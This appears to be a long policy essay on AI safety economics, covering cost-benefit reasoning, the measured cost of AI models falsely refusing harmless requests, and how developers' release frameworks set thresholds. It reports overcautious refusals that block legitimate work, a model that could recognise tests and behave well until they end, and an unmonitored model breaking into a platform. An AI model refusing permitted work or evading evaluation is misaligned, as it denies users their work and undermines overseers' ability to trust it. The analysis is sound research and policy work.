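Economists would expect some underinvestment in safety, because a company that delays a product to make it safer bears the whole cost, while nearly all the people it protects neither own shares in it nor work for it. Jones therefore asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research.

### Why a low total does not justify every measure

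A particular safety measure may be a waste of money even if society spends too little on AI safety overall. Suppose a government pays $1 billion to test AI models for dangerous abilities, but developers release the models whatever the results. The tests prevent nothing, and underspending by other countries doesn't make them more worthwhile.

Conversely, someone who thinks the total is already high enough should still support a cheap, effective measure, such as fixing a known security hole in an afternoon. Jones's model can't distinguish good measures from bad ones, because it treats all safety spending as a single product. He ends his slides by asking which strategies are effective.

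One way to judge a measure is to work out how well it would need to perform to pay for itself. RAND, an American research organisation, took this approach in an October 2025 report. The report explores what must be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify the costs, according to *September 11 2001 Terrorist Attacks*, a page listing RAND's research.

A safety measure can justify its cost even if it reduces the risk of extinction only very slightly. At $10 million per life, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so a $1 billion measure is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 3.4 million. Almost any measure might do that, but nobody could check whether it did.

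The same approach is much more informative for smaller accidents. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, another RAND publication, Jackson (2026) expects AI accidents to become a normal part of life and describes plausible incidents costing from millions to billions of dollars. If a type of incident costs $1 billion and has a 10% chance of happening each year, a safeguard that costs $20 million a year has to reduce that chance to 8% or less to break even. An insurer with a few years of data from many companies could tell whether it does.

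A charity or agency with a fixed budget also has to compare AI safety with its other options. A commenter on the online essay points out that the charities GiveWell recommends save lives for far less than $10 million each. To match GiveWell's figure of about $7,000 per death averted, $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to prevent about 143,000 expected deaths, which means lowering the chance of human extinction by 1 in 56,000. If the risk is 1%, that is a reduction of about one part in 560. A year of good research might achieve this, depending on which research the money pays for.

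### Irreversible losses and fat tails

British railways could try a cheap train protection system, see how many accidents remained, and then decide whether to buy a better one. Society can't learn from extinction this way. Growiec and Prettner argue that people would have to get a very powerful AI system's goals right at the first critical attempt, because once it had taken control they could no longer switch it off or reprogram it.

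This strengthens the case for acting before the evidence is complete, and for delaying an irreversible step if the delay would reveal whether it is safe. It applies less to failures that are reversible or at least survivable, such as the cases Jackson lists of AI agents leaking sensitive information or wiping a company's code. Those failures give developers a chance to correct mistakes before the stakes rise.

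Discounting also makes irreversible losses look smaller. In Growiec and Prettner's baseline, which uses a 3% discount rate, certain extinction 196 years from now is no worse than a 0.28% chance of extinction today. A planner who counted future generations equally would not accept that. But Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, point out that arguments based on the vast number of possible future people go too far, since they would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on catastrophic risks, and that a democratic government could use it.

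Cost-benefit analysis can also fail when the worst outcomes are too likely relative to their size. Suppose a $1 billion loss has a 10% chance, and each tenfold increase in size makes a loss five times less likely. The first loss adds $100 million to the expected loss, the next adds $200 million, the next $400 million, and the sum grows without limit. This is a *fat-tailed* distribution. If each tenfold increase instead made a loss 20 times less likely, each contribution would be half the previous one, and the expected loss would never exceed $200 million.

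In 2009 the economist Martin Weitzman applied what he called the "dismal theorem" to climate change. Scientists have too little data to rule out extreme warming, so the distribution of possible losses may have a fat tail. If the value of a little extra consumption also grows without limit as people approach destitution, the expected loss is infinite. Society should then be willing to pay almost anything to avoid it, and comparing the cost and benefit of the next reduction in risk is no longer useful.

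William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that the theorem fails if the tail is thinner or if even the worst outcome has a finite cost, because the expected loss is then finite. He also objected that the theorem would require unlimited spending on every remote hazard with a fat tail, and that people can often learn and change course before the worst happens.

Nordhaus's first point is convincing for AI. Jones, like Growiec and Prettner, puts a finite value on the loss of everyone alive, so their results can be large but not infinite. Nordhaus's point about changing course is weaker, because a loss of control might come too quickly to correct. Still, even if people get only one chance, they have to choose between safety measures that compete for the same money and researchers.

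### All-or-nothing safeguards and effects nobody can measure

Some AI safeguards, like a sea wall, achieve little until they are complete, whereas on Jones's curve the first dollar always achieves the most. Suppose ten publicly available models could each help someone design a lethal virus, and making one refuse reliably costs $100 million. Safeguarding nine achieves little if a terrorist can use the tenth, so a government should compare the full $1 billion with the benefit of safeguarding all ten, and should not start unless it expects to finish.

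A harder problem is that nobody can observe the effect of safety spending on extinction risk. Humanity's survival wouldn't show that the spending worked, because extinction probably wouldn't have happened anyway. Researchers can measure intermediate results, such as how often a safeguard withstands a determined attack, much as railways count trains that pass red signals. But railways know from experience how often passing a red signal leads to a crash, while nobody knows how often a failed safeguard would lead to a catastrophe.

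When a government doesn't know whether a large safety programme will work, paying to find out first can be worth more than funding the programme immediately. Suppose a $100 billion programme has an even chance of being useless or of producing $300 billion in benefits. Funding it now has an expected gain of $50 billion. If a $1 billion trial could show in advance whether the programme works, the government would go ahead only if it did, and the expected gain would almost double, to $99 billion. This assumes that the trial is reliable and that the danger doesn't arrive while it is running.

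### The objection from tiny probabilities

If the loss is large enough, even a tiny chance of it seems to justify any expense. Philosophers call this problem *Pascal's mugging*, after a story in which an unarmed mugger persuades Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet by promising an enormous reward. However little Pascal believes the promise, the mugger can name a reward big enough to make paying seem worthwhile.

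In *Rules for Robots*, written for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, Broughel argues that campaigners for AI regulation use extinction in the same way, to shut down debate about costs. In such cases, he would set aside the cost-benefit calculation and ask for evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed solution would work. He also warns that restrictions carry their own risks. A pause in AI development, for example, might hold back careful companies while hostile states or terrorists caught up.

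The usual reply is that the disputed probabilities are not tiny. Jones told Stanford GSB (2026) that even a 1% risk, not just a 90% one, justifies economically large measures. A 1% risk over ten years is about 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the level that British regulators consider unacceptable for the public. Growiec and Prettner collect estimates of p(doom) from below 0.01% to above 95%. Expert forecasters' estimate of 0.38% is near the bottom of that range, but still slightly above the Covid death rate in Jones's comparison. Spread over a century, a risk of 0.01%, the lowest estimate, would be one in a million a year, which British regulators treat as broadly acceptable.

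This answers Broughel's objection for the risk as a whole but not for each measure. Someone who defends a $1 billion programme because it might lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 3.4 million is relying on a tiny probability that nobody has estimated from evidence. It can be reasonable to act on a small probability, as people do when they wear a seat belt, which is very unlikely to save them on any particular trip. But crash records show how often seat belts save lives, and no such records exist for most AI safeguards.

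The evidence Broughel demands has to be obtainable before an extinction happens. He accepts that strict rules make sense when a harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, and gives the example of software that would make it easy to produce dangerous pathogens. Experts can test whether a model gives useful help with producing pathogens, and whether a safeguard blocks that help, without agreeing on the overall probability of an AI catastrophe.

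## How cautious an AI assistant should be: the measured cost of refusing harmless requests

Nobody can observe how much safety spending lowers the risk of extinction, but researchers can measure the cost of an AI assistant's readiness to refuse requests. An assistant can err by helping with a harmful request (a *missed harm*) or by refusing a harmless one (a *false refusal*). *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", a routine question about stopping a computer program, which a model may refuse because it resembles a question about killing an animal.

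Developers make an assistant stricter by training it to refuse more, giving it written instructions, or adding *classifiers*, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look dangerous.

### Three settings for one filter

Suppose an assistant receives a million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones a day, and its developer can choose among three filter settings. All the figures are invented.

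| Setting | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests refused | Extra false refusals per extra harmful request stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 80 | 1,000 | 12.5 |
| Medium | 90 | 5,000 | 400 |
| Strict | 95 | 30,000 | 5,000 |

The strict setting refuses only 3% of harmless requests, or about 316 for each harmful request it stops. But compared with the medium setting, it stops five more harmful requests and refuses 25,000 more harmless ones, or 5,000 for each additional harmful request stopped.

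That figure is the product of two ratios:

(rise in share of harmless requests refused ÷ rise in share of harmful requests stopped) × (harmless requests ÷ harmful requests)

For the step from medium to strict, this is (2.5% ÷ 5%) × 10,000 = 5,000. The first ratio depends on the filter and the second on who uses the assistant. With 10,000 harmful requests a day instead of 100, the same step would cause 50 false refusals per harmful request stopped, and with one a day it would cause 500,000.

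Developers don't seem to publish the actual share of requests that are harmful. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the model's filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but it did not say how many of those sessions were harmful.

### What developers measure

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 compares a looser and a stricter version of several models. The looser version is the model alone, accessed through the company's API. The stricter version is the model in the claude.ai app, with written instructions from Anthropic, some about safety. The test prompts cover 16 sensitive subjects in seven languages. The last column below assumes 1,000 harmless requests on these subjects for every harmful one.

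| Model | Harmful requests not handled safely, API → app | Harmless requests refused, API → app | Extra false refusals per extra harmful request stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% → 0.47% | 0% → 0.34% | 70 |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% → 1.46% | 0.09% → 0.47% | 173 |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% → 0.46% | 0.01% → 0.59% | 223 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% → 0.80% | 0.59% → 1.54% | 375 |

For each unsafe answer they removed, the instructions caused about five times as many false refusals in Sonnet 5 as in Fable 5.1, partly because Fable 5.1 gave more unsafe answers to begin with. Some of those answers may not have been very harmful. In one, the model declined to give an injection dose but then explained how to make an injection safer, and Anthropic's deliberately strict grading can count such detail as a failure.

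### Why the same model can score 0.5% or 24%

False-refusal rates depend heavily on the prompts used. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) explains that two older benchmarks, XSTest and OR-Bench, established the measure with harmless prompts that contain risky-sounding words. Recent models rarely fail most of the classic tests. But Opus 5 refused 23.6% of prompts on the hard version of OR-Bench, according to *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), compared with at most 0.47% in Anthropic's own test.

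The main reason, apart from the harder prompts, is that Anthropic ran its test without the filters it uses in production. On OR-Bench, a filter blocked 17.4% of the prompts before the model could finish an answer, and the model refused another 6.2%. System card results from tests without the filters can therefore miss most of the false refusals users experience.

The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. A program that looked for standard refusal phrases put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8% across a broader set of prompts. Judging whole answers gave a lower rate, 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered anyway.

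The average refusal rate understates how often specialists have harmless requests refused. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, found that the company's filters raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. The filters wrongly blocked 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry test, but 26% of those from a graduate-level one.

*BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the benign sequences, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76.4% and 6.6%. Sonnet 5 refused almost six times as many benign sequences, but the difference on toxins was small enough to be due to chance.

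These rates can also change after release, so a rate measured at launch may soon be out of date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) uses 542 prompts, written by expert biologists and sorted into three tiers: topics to restrict for everyone, topics to open only to verified researchers, and topics to open to all. In early November 2026, one Anthropic model's score for answering benign prompts rose from about 37% to 57%.

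### What the filters cost to run

Filters also use computing power, and the ones in *Constitutional Classifiers* added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. For cybersecurity, Anthropic now uses a two-stage design. A *probe*, which reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic, and a separate AI model examines only what the probe flags. If the probe cost almost nothing and flagged 5% of traffic, a second stage as expensive as the 2025 filters would add only about 1.2% to the total cost.

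*Constitutional Classifiers* found that, at the same level of protection, larger classifiers generally blocked fewer legitimate chemistry questions. A developer can therefore reduce false refusals by using a larger classifier instead of accepting more missed harms, which is sometimes worth the extra computing cost.

### Answering part of the question

In August 2025 OpenAI changed how it trained its models to handle risky requests. Its earlier models decided whether a request was harmful, then either answered or refused. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* illustrates the problem with a question about the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display, which may come from someone planning a celebration or building a bomb. The new training rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules, so the assistant could explain the general principles and leave out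 the figures.

This may reduce both kinds of error, because an honest user gets something useful and a dangerous one doesn't get the crucial details. OpenAI trained GPT-5 this way and reports that it was much more helpful overall than the older o3 model, was safer on questions with both good and bad uses, and made less severe mistakes. Some of the improvement could come from GPT-5 being a newer model, but OpenAI says it found the same pattern in controlled experiments.

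Partial answers are hard to score, though. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), human evaluators had to count an answer as a refusal if it looked helpful but withheld the core information. In Anthropic's newest test on influence campaigns, partial help towards a harmful goal counts as harmful. A partial answer could count as a false refusal in one test and a missed harm in another, so whether a model improves on both measures depends partly on how strictly each test is graded.

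### Insults and mass-casualty weapons

How strict the filter should be depends on how much harm a request does when the filter misses it. Suppose refusing a harmless request costs the user $1 in lost time. In the invented example, moving from the medium setting to the strict one then costs $5,000 for each extra harmful request stopped. If the harmful requests are for insults and each insult does $10 of harm, even the loose setting isn't worthwhile, because it costs $12.50 for each insult it stops.

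Now suppose the harmful requests are for help with a biological weapon, and one in a million of them would lead to an attack that kills 1,000 people. Stopping one request prevents 0.001 expected deaths, which is worth $13,000 if the value of a statistical life is $13 million. The strict setting therefore passes easily, and the margin would be larger if the attack could also do irreversible damage to society.

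But requests for such weapons are probably much rarer than requests for insults. If only one request in a million is for a weapon, the last step costs $500,000 per request stopped and is no longer worth it. The developer can solve this by applying the strict filter only to biology. If 1% of requests concern biology and every weapons request is among them, there are again 10,000 harmless requests for each harmful one, and the cost falls back to $5,000. All the false refusals from the strict filter then fall on people asking about biology.

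### Who pays for the caution

Anthropic made roughly this choice with Fable 5, but used a much broader filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch. Its tests had shown that Fable 5 could give someone making a biological weapon help they could not find elsewhere. The company argues that waiting for a better filter would have delayed the model for everybody by weeks or months.

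In August 2026, about two months after the launch, a new version of the filter cut the number of blocked biology requests by about 85%. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that harmless requests had triggered the old filter and stopped some sessions mid-task. Anthropic says the new version still generally catches dangerous requests, but its announcement gives no detection rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the new version misses more of them than the old one did.

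People usually defend a strict filter by arguing that a false refusal does little damage and is easy to recover from, while some missed harms are serious and hard to undo. This is often true. When the filter blocked a question in Anthropic's own apps, a less capable Claude model answered instead. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad, but still thought Fable 5 was clearly the best model available.

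A case from medical research also supports the defence. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher describes asking several models how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, breaks open human cells. Laboratories use saponin to remove human DNA from a patient's sample so they can identify an infection. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Models that anyone can download answered the question, and the molecular biologist who wrote it graded the two best answers at 85%. The refusal cost a few cents, and the researcher had other answers within minutes.

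But when answers are easy to find elsewhere, refusing also does less good, because a dangerous user can switch models too. When no other model is as good, as Anthropic believes is the case for Fable 5 in some areas of biology, blocking a dangerous request achieves more, but a doctor or vaccine researcher who is wrongly refused also loses more.

Recovering from a refusal is harder when software is using the model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that a flagged API request to Fable 5 produced an outright refusal unless the customer had enabled a fallback. An automated job could therefore fail overnight with nobody to rephrase the request.

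It is harder still when users don't know that a safeguard has affected the answer. They can go elsewhere if they see a refusal, but they may rely on a deliberately worse answer if they don't know it is worse. At launch, Fable 5 had a hidden safeguard against some work on building advanced AI. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations accounted for 0.1% of traffic, the safeguard would affect up to about 30% of their requests. After researchers protested, Anthropic made the safeguard visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff".

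Caution also hampers defensive security work, because finding a flaw to fix it looks much like finding one to exploit it. Fable 5.1 still blocks more defensive coding than Opus 5. Anthropic now lets it look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but not in compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to work from. Partly because of this change, Anthropic expects about 60% fewer interventions from its security filters per coding session than with Fable 5, according to *Made with Fable 5.1*. A rule based on what attackers and defenders typically need can reduce false refusals with little loss of safety.

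Unlike research-ethics boards, developers have a reason to correct excessive caution, because frustrated customers can leave. But most victims of a missed harm aren't the developer's customers, so competition may lead developers to make filters too loose, especially for rare and severe harms.

### Access for verified users

A developer can also vet some users and give them a looser setting, instead of choosing one setting for everyone. Suppose that half of the strict setting's 30,000 false refusals in the example fall on professionals, that the developer can vet all of these professionals, and that only one of the 100 harmful requests comes from a vetted account. Moving just these users to the loose setting cuts their false refusals from 15,000 to 500 and lets through an average of 0.15 more harmful requests. That avoids almost 100,000 false refusals for each extra harmful request let through,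 compared with 5,000 when everyone moves from strict to medium.

Anthropic sells the same underlying model in two forms. Fable has strict filters and is open to everyone, while Mythos has looser ones for vetted organisations. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Some of the gap may be chance, but it suggests that filters against misuse can hinder ordinary programming.

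Vetting has to be good for this to work, since someone who steals a verified account gets the looser filter. In a 2025 report, Anthropic said it manually checked whether an organisation was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and protected its information well. That takes time and favours established institutions. In September 2026 only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. By November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that Anthropic had expanded its verification programmes for biology and security. A student or a small foreign clinic may still struggle to qualify, so verification doesn't remove the need for a more accurate public filter.

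## How AI developers decide that a model is safe enough to release

Companies that build *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models of the time, use a *safety framework* to decide whether to release a model. This is a published policy on which dangers they test for and which safeguards they then require. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, surveys twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

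### From a named danger to a release decision

The usual steps are easiest to follow in OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra in the summer of 2026.

A developer starts by naming a danger and the abilities that would make it much worse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. For each danger OpenAI sets *capability thresholds*, levels of ability at which it requires more safeguards. A model reaches the "High" threshold for cyberattacks if, for example, it can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before releasing a High model, and for a Critical model it requires them during development too.

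Next, the developer tests the model. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability (OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*). It therefore tightened security, paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new rules, and monitored the rest. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra was Critical, the first of its models to reach that level (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*).

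Finally, the developer judges the risk that remains. OpenAI will release a model rated High or Critical only if the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but it doesn't define "sufficiently". An online critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

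Astra also reached the top threshold, Critical, before OpenAI had decided how to handle a model at that level. Under the framework, the company must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In 2025 it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Instead, it wrote new security rules while it was training and testing Astra. OpenAI still paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold because of the threshold.

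A threshold doesn't protect against an ability the developer fails to notice. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had underestimated what another unreleased model could do, so the company was not monitoring the model when it broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### What Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI accept

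Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. OpenAI announced in August that it would rewrite its 2025 framework, but no new version seems to have appeared by early December.

| Developer | Residual risk it accepts | Numerical limit | Who decides |
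|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risks "justified by corresponding benefits" | None | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google | An "acceptable level", considering how well safeguards work, how wide the release is, what other public models can do, and past incidents | None | An internal governance body |
| OpenAI | Whatever remains once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | None | The company's leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group |

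OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. This definition doesn't set a limit on how likely such harm is allowed to be.

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels". In February 2026 the company replaced this promise with public goals, regular risk reports, and recommendations for the whole industry that it doesn't commit to following alone. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the world could end up less safe.

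That is a fair worry, but the new test leaves Anthropic to weigh the risks and benefits of its own product, much as a British railway operator does when it decides whether to fit a barrier. Anthropic must get an outside review of a risk report only if its oversight trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that can automate AI research and omits information that outsiders would need. It must also commission an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it followed its own procedures.

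Google has a similar weakness. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an assessment of the latest version of the company's safety framework, concludes that Google still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. In November 2026, OpenAI began letting four outside groups examine its models and safeguards from inside the company (OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). This should make it harder to overlook bad evidence, although OpenAI's leaders still decide whether to release a model.

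### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a more direct test than capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). Their test is a *risk threshold*, which sets how much risk is too much. For example, a developer might decide that a model must not add more than a set number of percentage points to the chance that criminals cause a certain amount of damage.

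A risk threshold is better grounded, because equally capable models can pose very different risks if one has good filters and the other has none. But it's much easier to test what a model can do than to estimate how much harm it will cause. Koessler and her co-authors therefore recommended that companies first choose a risk threshold, use it to work out their capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those. They thought regulators had the best claim to decide how much risk is acceptable.

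Companies have mostly adopted the capability thresholds without the risk thresholds that were supposed to justify them. METR found that capability thresholds are common in developers' policies, but none of the three frameworks in the table derives them from a stated level of risk. Elon Musk's company xAI came closer to stating one in 2025, when it required its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. But that figure measures how well a safeguard works, and a 5% failure rate could be harmless or disastrous depending on the query.

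Developers can sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with EU law. The code requires them to set *risk acceptance criteria*, the stated conditions under which they judge a residual risk acceptable. For each major risk, a developer normally has to define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. The developer must leave a safety margin for errors and may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Risk estimates are optional, so a developer can comply without saying how many expected deaths it would accept.

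OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets the Code, has three tiers each for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The top tier for cyberattacks is almost identical to the existing Critical threshold. The framework has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation, such as election interference. OpenAI thinks it can handle manipulation better by monitoring models after release.

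The document also covers smaller disasters, including single incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. It allows OpenAI to deploy a model when the residual risk is "within acceptable levels" but gives no number for those levels. The Code has made the company describe its procedure more fully, but has not made it state how much risk it accepts.

### Turning a limit on deaths into a test

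Suppose a regulator decided that one model may cause no more than 10 expected deaths a year through biological attacks. The developer could estimate

expected deaths per year = A × p × D × s.

Here A is the number of people a year who seriously try to use the model for an attack, p is how much its unfiltered help raises their chance of success, and D is the number of deaths in a successful attack. The last term, s, is the share of attackers who get past the safeguards. If A is 20, p is 1% and D is 10,000, then

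20 × 0.01 × 10,000 × s = 2,000 × s.

The limit of 10 deaths requires s to be at most 0.5%, so the safeguards must stop at least 199 of every 200 attackers. The developer could test this by hiring experts to attack the model. If 600 experts tried independently and all failed, the developer could be about 95% confident that s is below 0.5%.

The same figures produce a capability threshold. Without safeguards, s is 1, and the model meets the limit only if it raises an attacker's chance of success by no more than 1 in 20,000. No experiment could detect an effect that small, so the developer would have to use a cruder sign, such as whether the model gives novices meaningful help.

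A and D are guesses. Few people have attempted biological attacks, and a successful one could kill nobody or millions. Researchers can partly measure p by comparing how novices perform harmless laboratory tasks with and without the model, but they still have to guess how those results carry over to weapons. If A, p and D were each three times as high as assumed, a model that only just passed the test would cause 270 expected deaths a year.

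Even s is less certain than it seems from 600 failed attacks, because real attackers copy one another. If somebody publishes a trick that defeats the safeguards, s could jump to nearly 100%. Expected deaths would then run at 2,000 a year and reach the annual limit of 10 in less than two days. A test of the safeguards should therefore also measure how quickly the developer can find and fix such a failure.

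### When a rival releases a similar model without safeguards

In AI policy, *marginal risk* means the risk a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. (Economists use "marginal" for the effect of the next step.) All three companies consider marginal risk when deciding how much protection is enough.

OpenAI may weaken its own safeguard requirements if it confirms that a rival has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. It must announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and judge that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully. Google treats similarly capable public models with few safeguards as a sign that its own release adds little risk. If Anthropic relies on a comparison with competitors, it must publish the comparison. If the comparison plays a major role in a decision, Anthropic's board and its oversight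 body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must both approve.

The argument for such a clause is that safeguards prevent less harm when attackers can use another model. Suppose an unprotected public model causes 100 expected deaths a year. A second, equally capable model without safeguards might add only five, because most attackers already have the help they need. If safeguards on the second model cost $200 million a year, largely because they block harmless questions from doctors and researchers, they cost $40 million per death prevented. If the first model did not exist, the same safeguards would prevent 100 deaths at $2 million each.

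Critics object that a developer's recklessness is not excused because its competitors are reckless too. American law has a well-known precedent in the *T.J. Hooper* case. Two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey in 1928 after missing the weather forecast because they had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a radio would have protected the barges whatever other tugs carried, while a filter on one model does little if attackers can switch to a model without one.

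The clause causes more trouble when every developer uses it. Suppose ten developers have equally capable models with full safeguards, and one drops its safeguards, raising expected deaths from zero to 100 a year. Each of the other nine calculates that doing the same would add only five deaths, so they all do, and the total reaches 145. If the first developer then restored its safeguards alone, it would prevent only about five deaths, although all ten together could prevent 145. Someone therefore has to judge the safeguards as a set, like the sections of the sea wall that each looked worthless.

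OpenAI has promised to keep its safeguards stronger than its rival's, so it can't match the worst developer, but it could still weaken them almost to that level. Anthropic warned that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the marginal-risk clause can similarly let those developers set the standard for safeguards.

Anthropic also makes some commitments that encourage joint restraint. If it has strong evidence that all its leading competitors have contained catastrophic risk, it will match their protection and delay its own releases if necessary. It will also delay releases if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case for safety. But it admits it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold.

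The clause is easiest to defend when the rival's model is already free to download, because nobody can recall the copies. If the rival runs its model as an online service, it can still restore the safeguards, so other developers should press it to do so before weakening their own.

### Borrowing from nuclear power and aviation

The nuclear power and aviation industries had to decide how safe is safe enough long before AI developers did, and some researchers want to apply those industries' methods to AI.

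One proposal is to apply ALARP, the British duty to reduce risk until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Developers would have to keep improving safeguards even after meeting a risk limit. In the example with 10 expected deaths a year, reducing the share of attackers who get through from 0.5% to 0.1% would prevent eight of them. At $13 million per death, that is worth $104 million, and with a disproportion factor of 3 the developer would have to spend up to $312 million. This figure depends on guesses about inputs such as the number of attackers. If the assumed number is ten times too high, the figure falls to about $31 million.

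The British rule on established good practice would be more useful, because it doesn't require anyone to estimate deaths. Anthropic already has something similar. If a competitor introduces a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at comparable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a release.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. British nuclear operators have to write them. Google uses one when a model reaches a critical capability level, and ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies, reports that an internal governance body must approve the safety case before a broad release. If the developer publishes the safety case, outsiders can see which claim its conclusion depends on.

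Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, takes a similar form. It describes severe, pervasive and undetected *misalignment*, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, as "very unlikely", and catastrophic harm from such misalignment as "somewhat likely to be mitigated". A reader who takes these phrases to mean 5% and 60% would put the chance that the problem exists and goes unmitigated at 2%, while one who takes them to mean 1% and 80% would put it at 0.2%. Verbal likelihoods avoid false precision, but here readers could differ tenfold on how much risk the company is accepting.

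A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and missed serious dangers. An AI company that writes its safety case shortly before a planned launch faces the same temptation to assume its model is safe.

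Numerical limits work best where there are long records of accidents. Aviation regulators require any single failure that would be catastrophic to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. They derived this limit from a record of roughly one serious accident per million hours, about a tenth of them due to faults in aircraft systems. That gave a target of one in 10 million hours for all such faults, which they divided among an assumed 100 possible failures. AI has no comparable record of catastrophes. For software, even aviation regulators specify how rigorously engineers must develop and check it instead of asking for a failure probability, because they don't trust anyone to calculate one.

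Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, object that these methods assume knowledge nobody has. Engineers understand how a reactor works and how its parts fail, but nobody understands a large AI model in that much detail. In *What AI Evaluations for Preventing Catastrophic Risks Can and Cannot Do* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI argue that tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't show that it lacks one, since somebody may later find a better way to bring it out. OpenAI accepts this and treats its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

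The objection is strongest for loss of control, because a capable model might recognise a test and behave well until it is over. It is weaker for misuse, because a developer can pay people to attack its safeguards much as criminals would. In both cases, a limit could still be useful if the developer had to prove that its model met it, as a British employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. A developer that did not know whether its model met the limit would then be unable to release it. But if MIRI's researchers are right that nobody can prove this, the rule would in effect ban the most capable models, and its supporters should defend it as a ban.

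### Limits on capability and the perplexity yardstick

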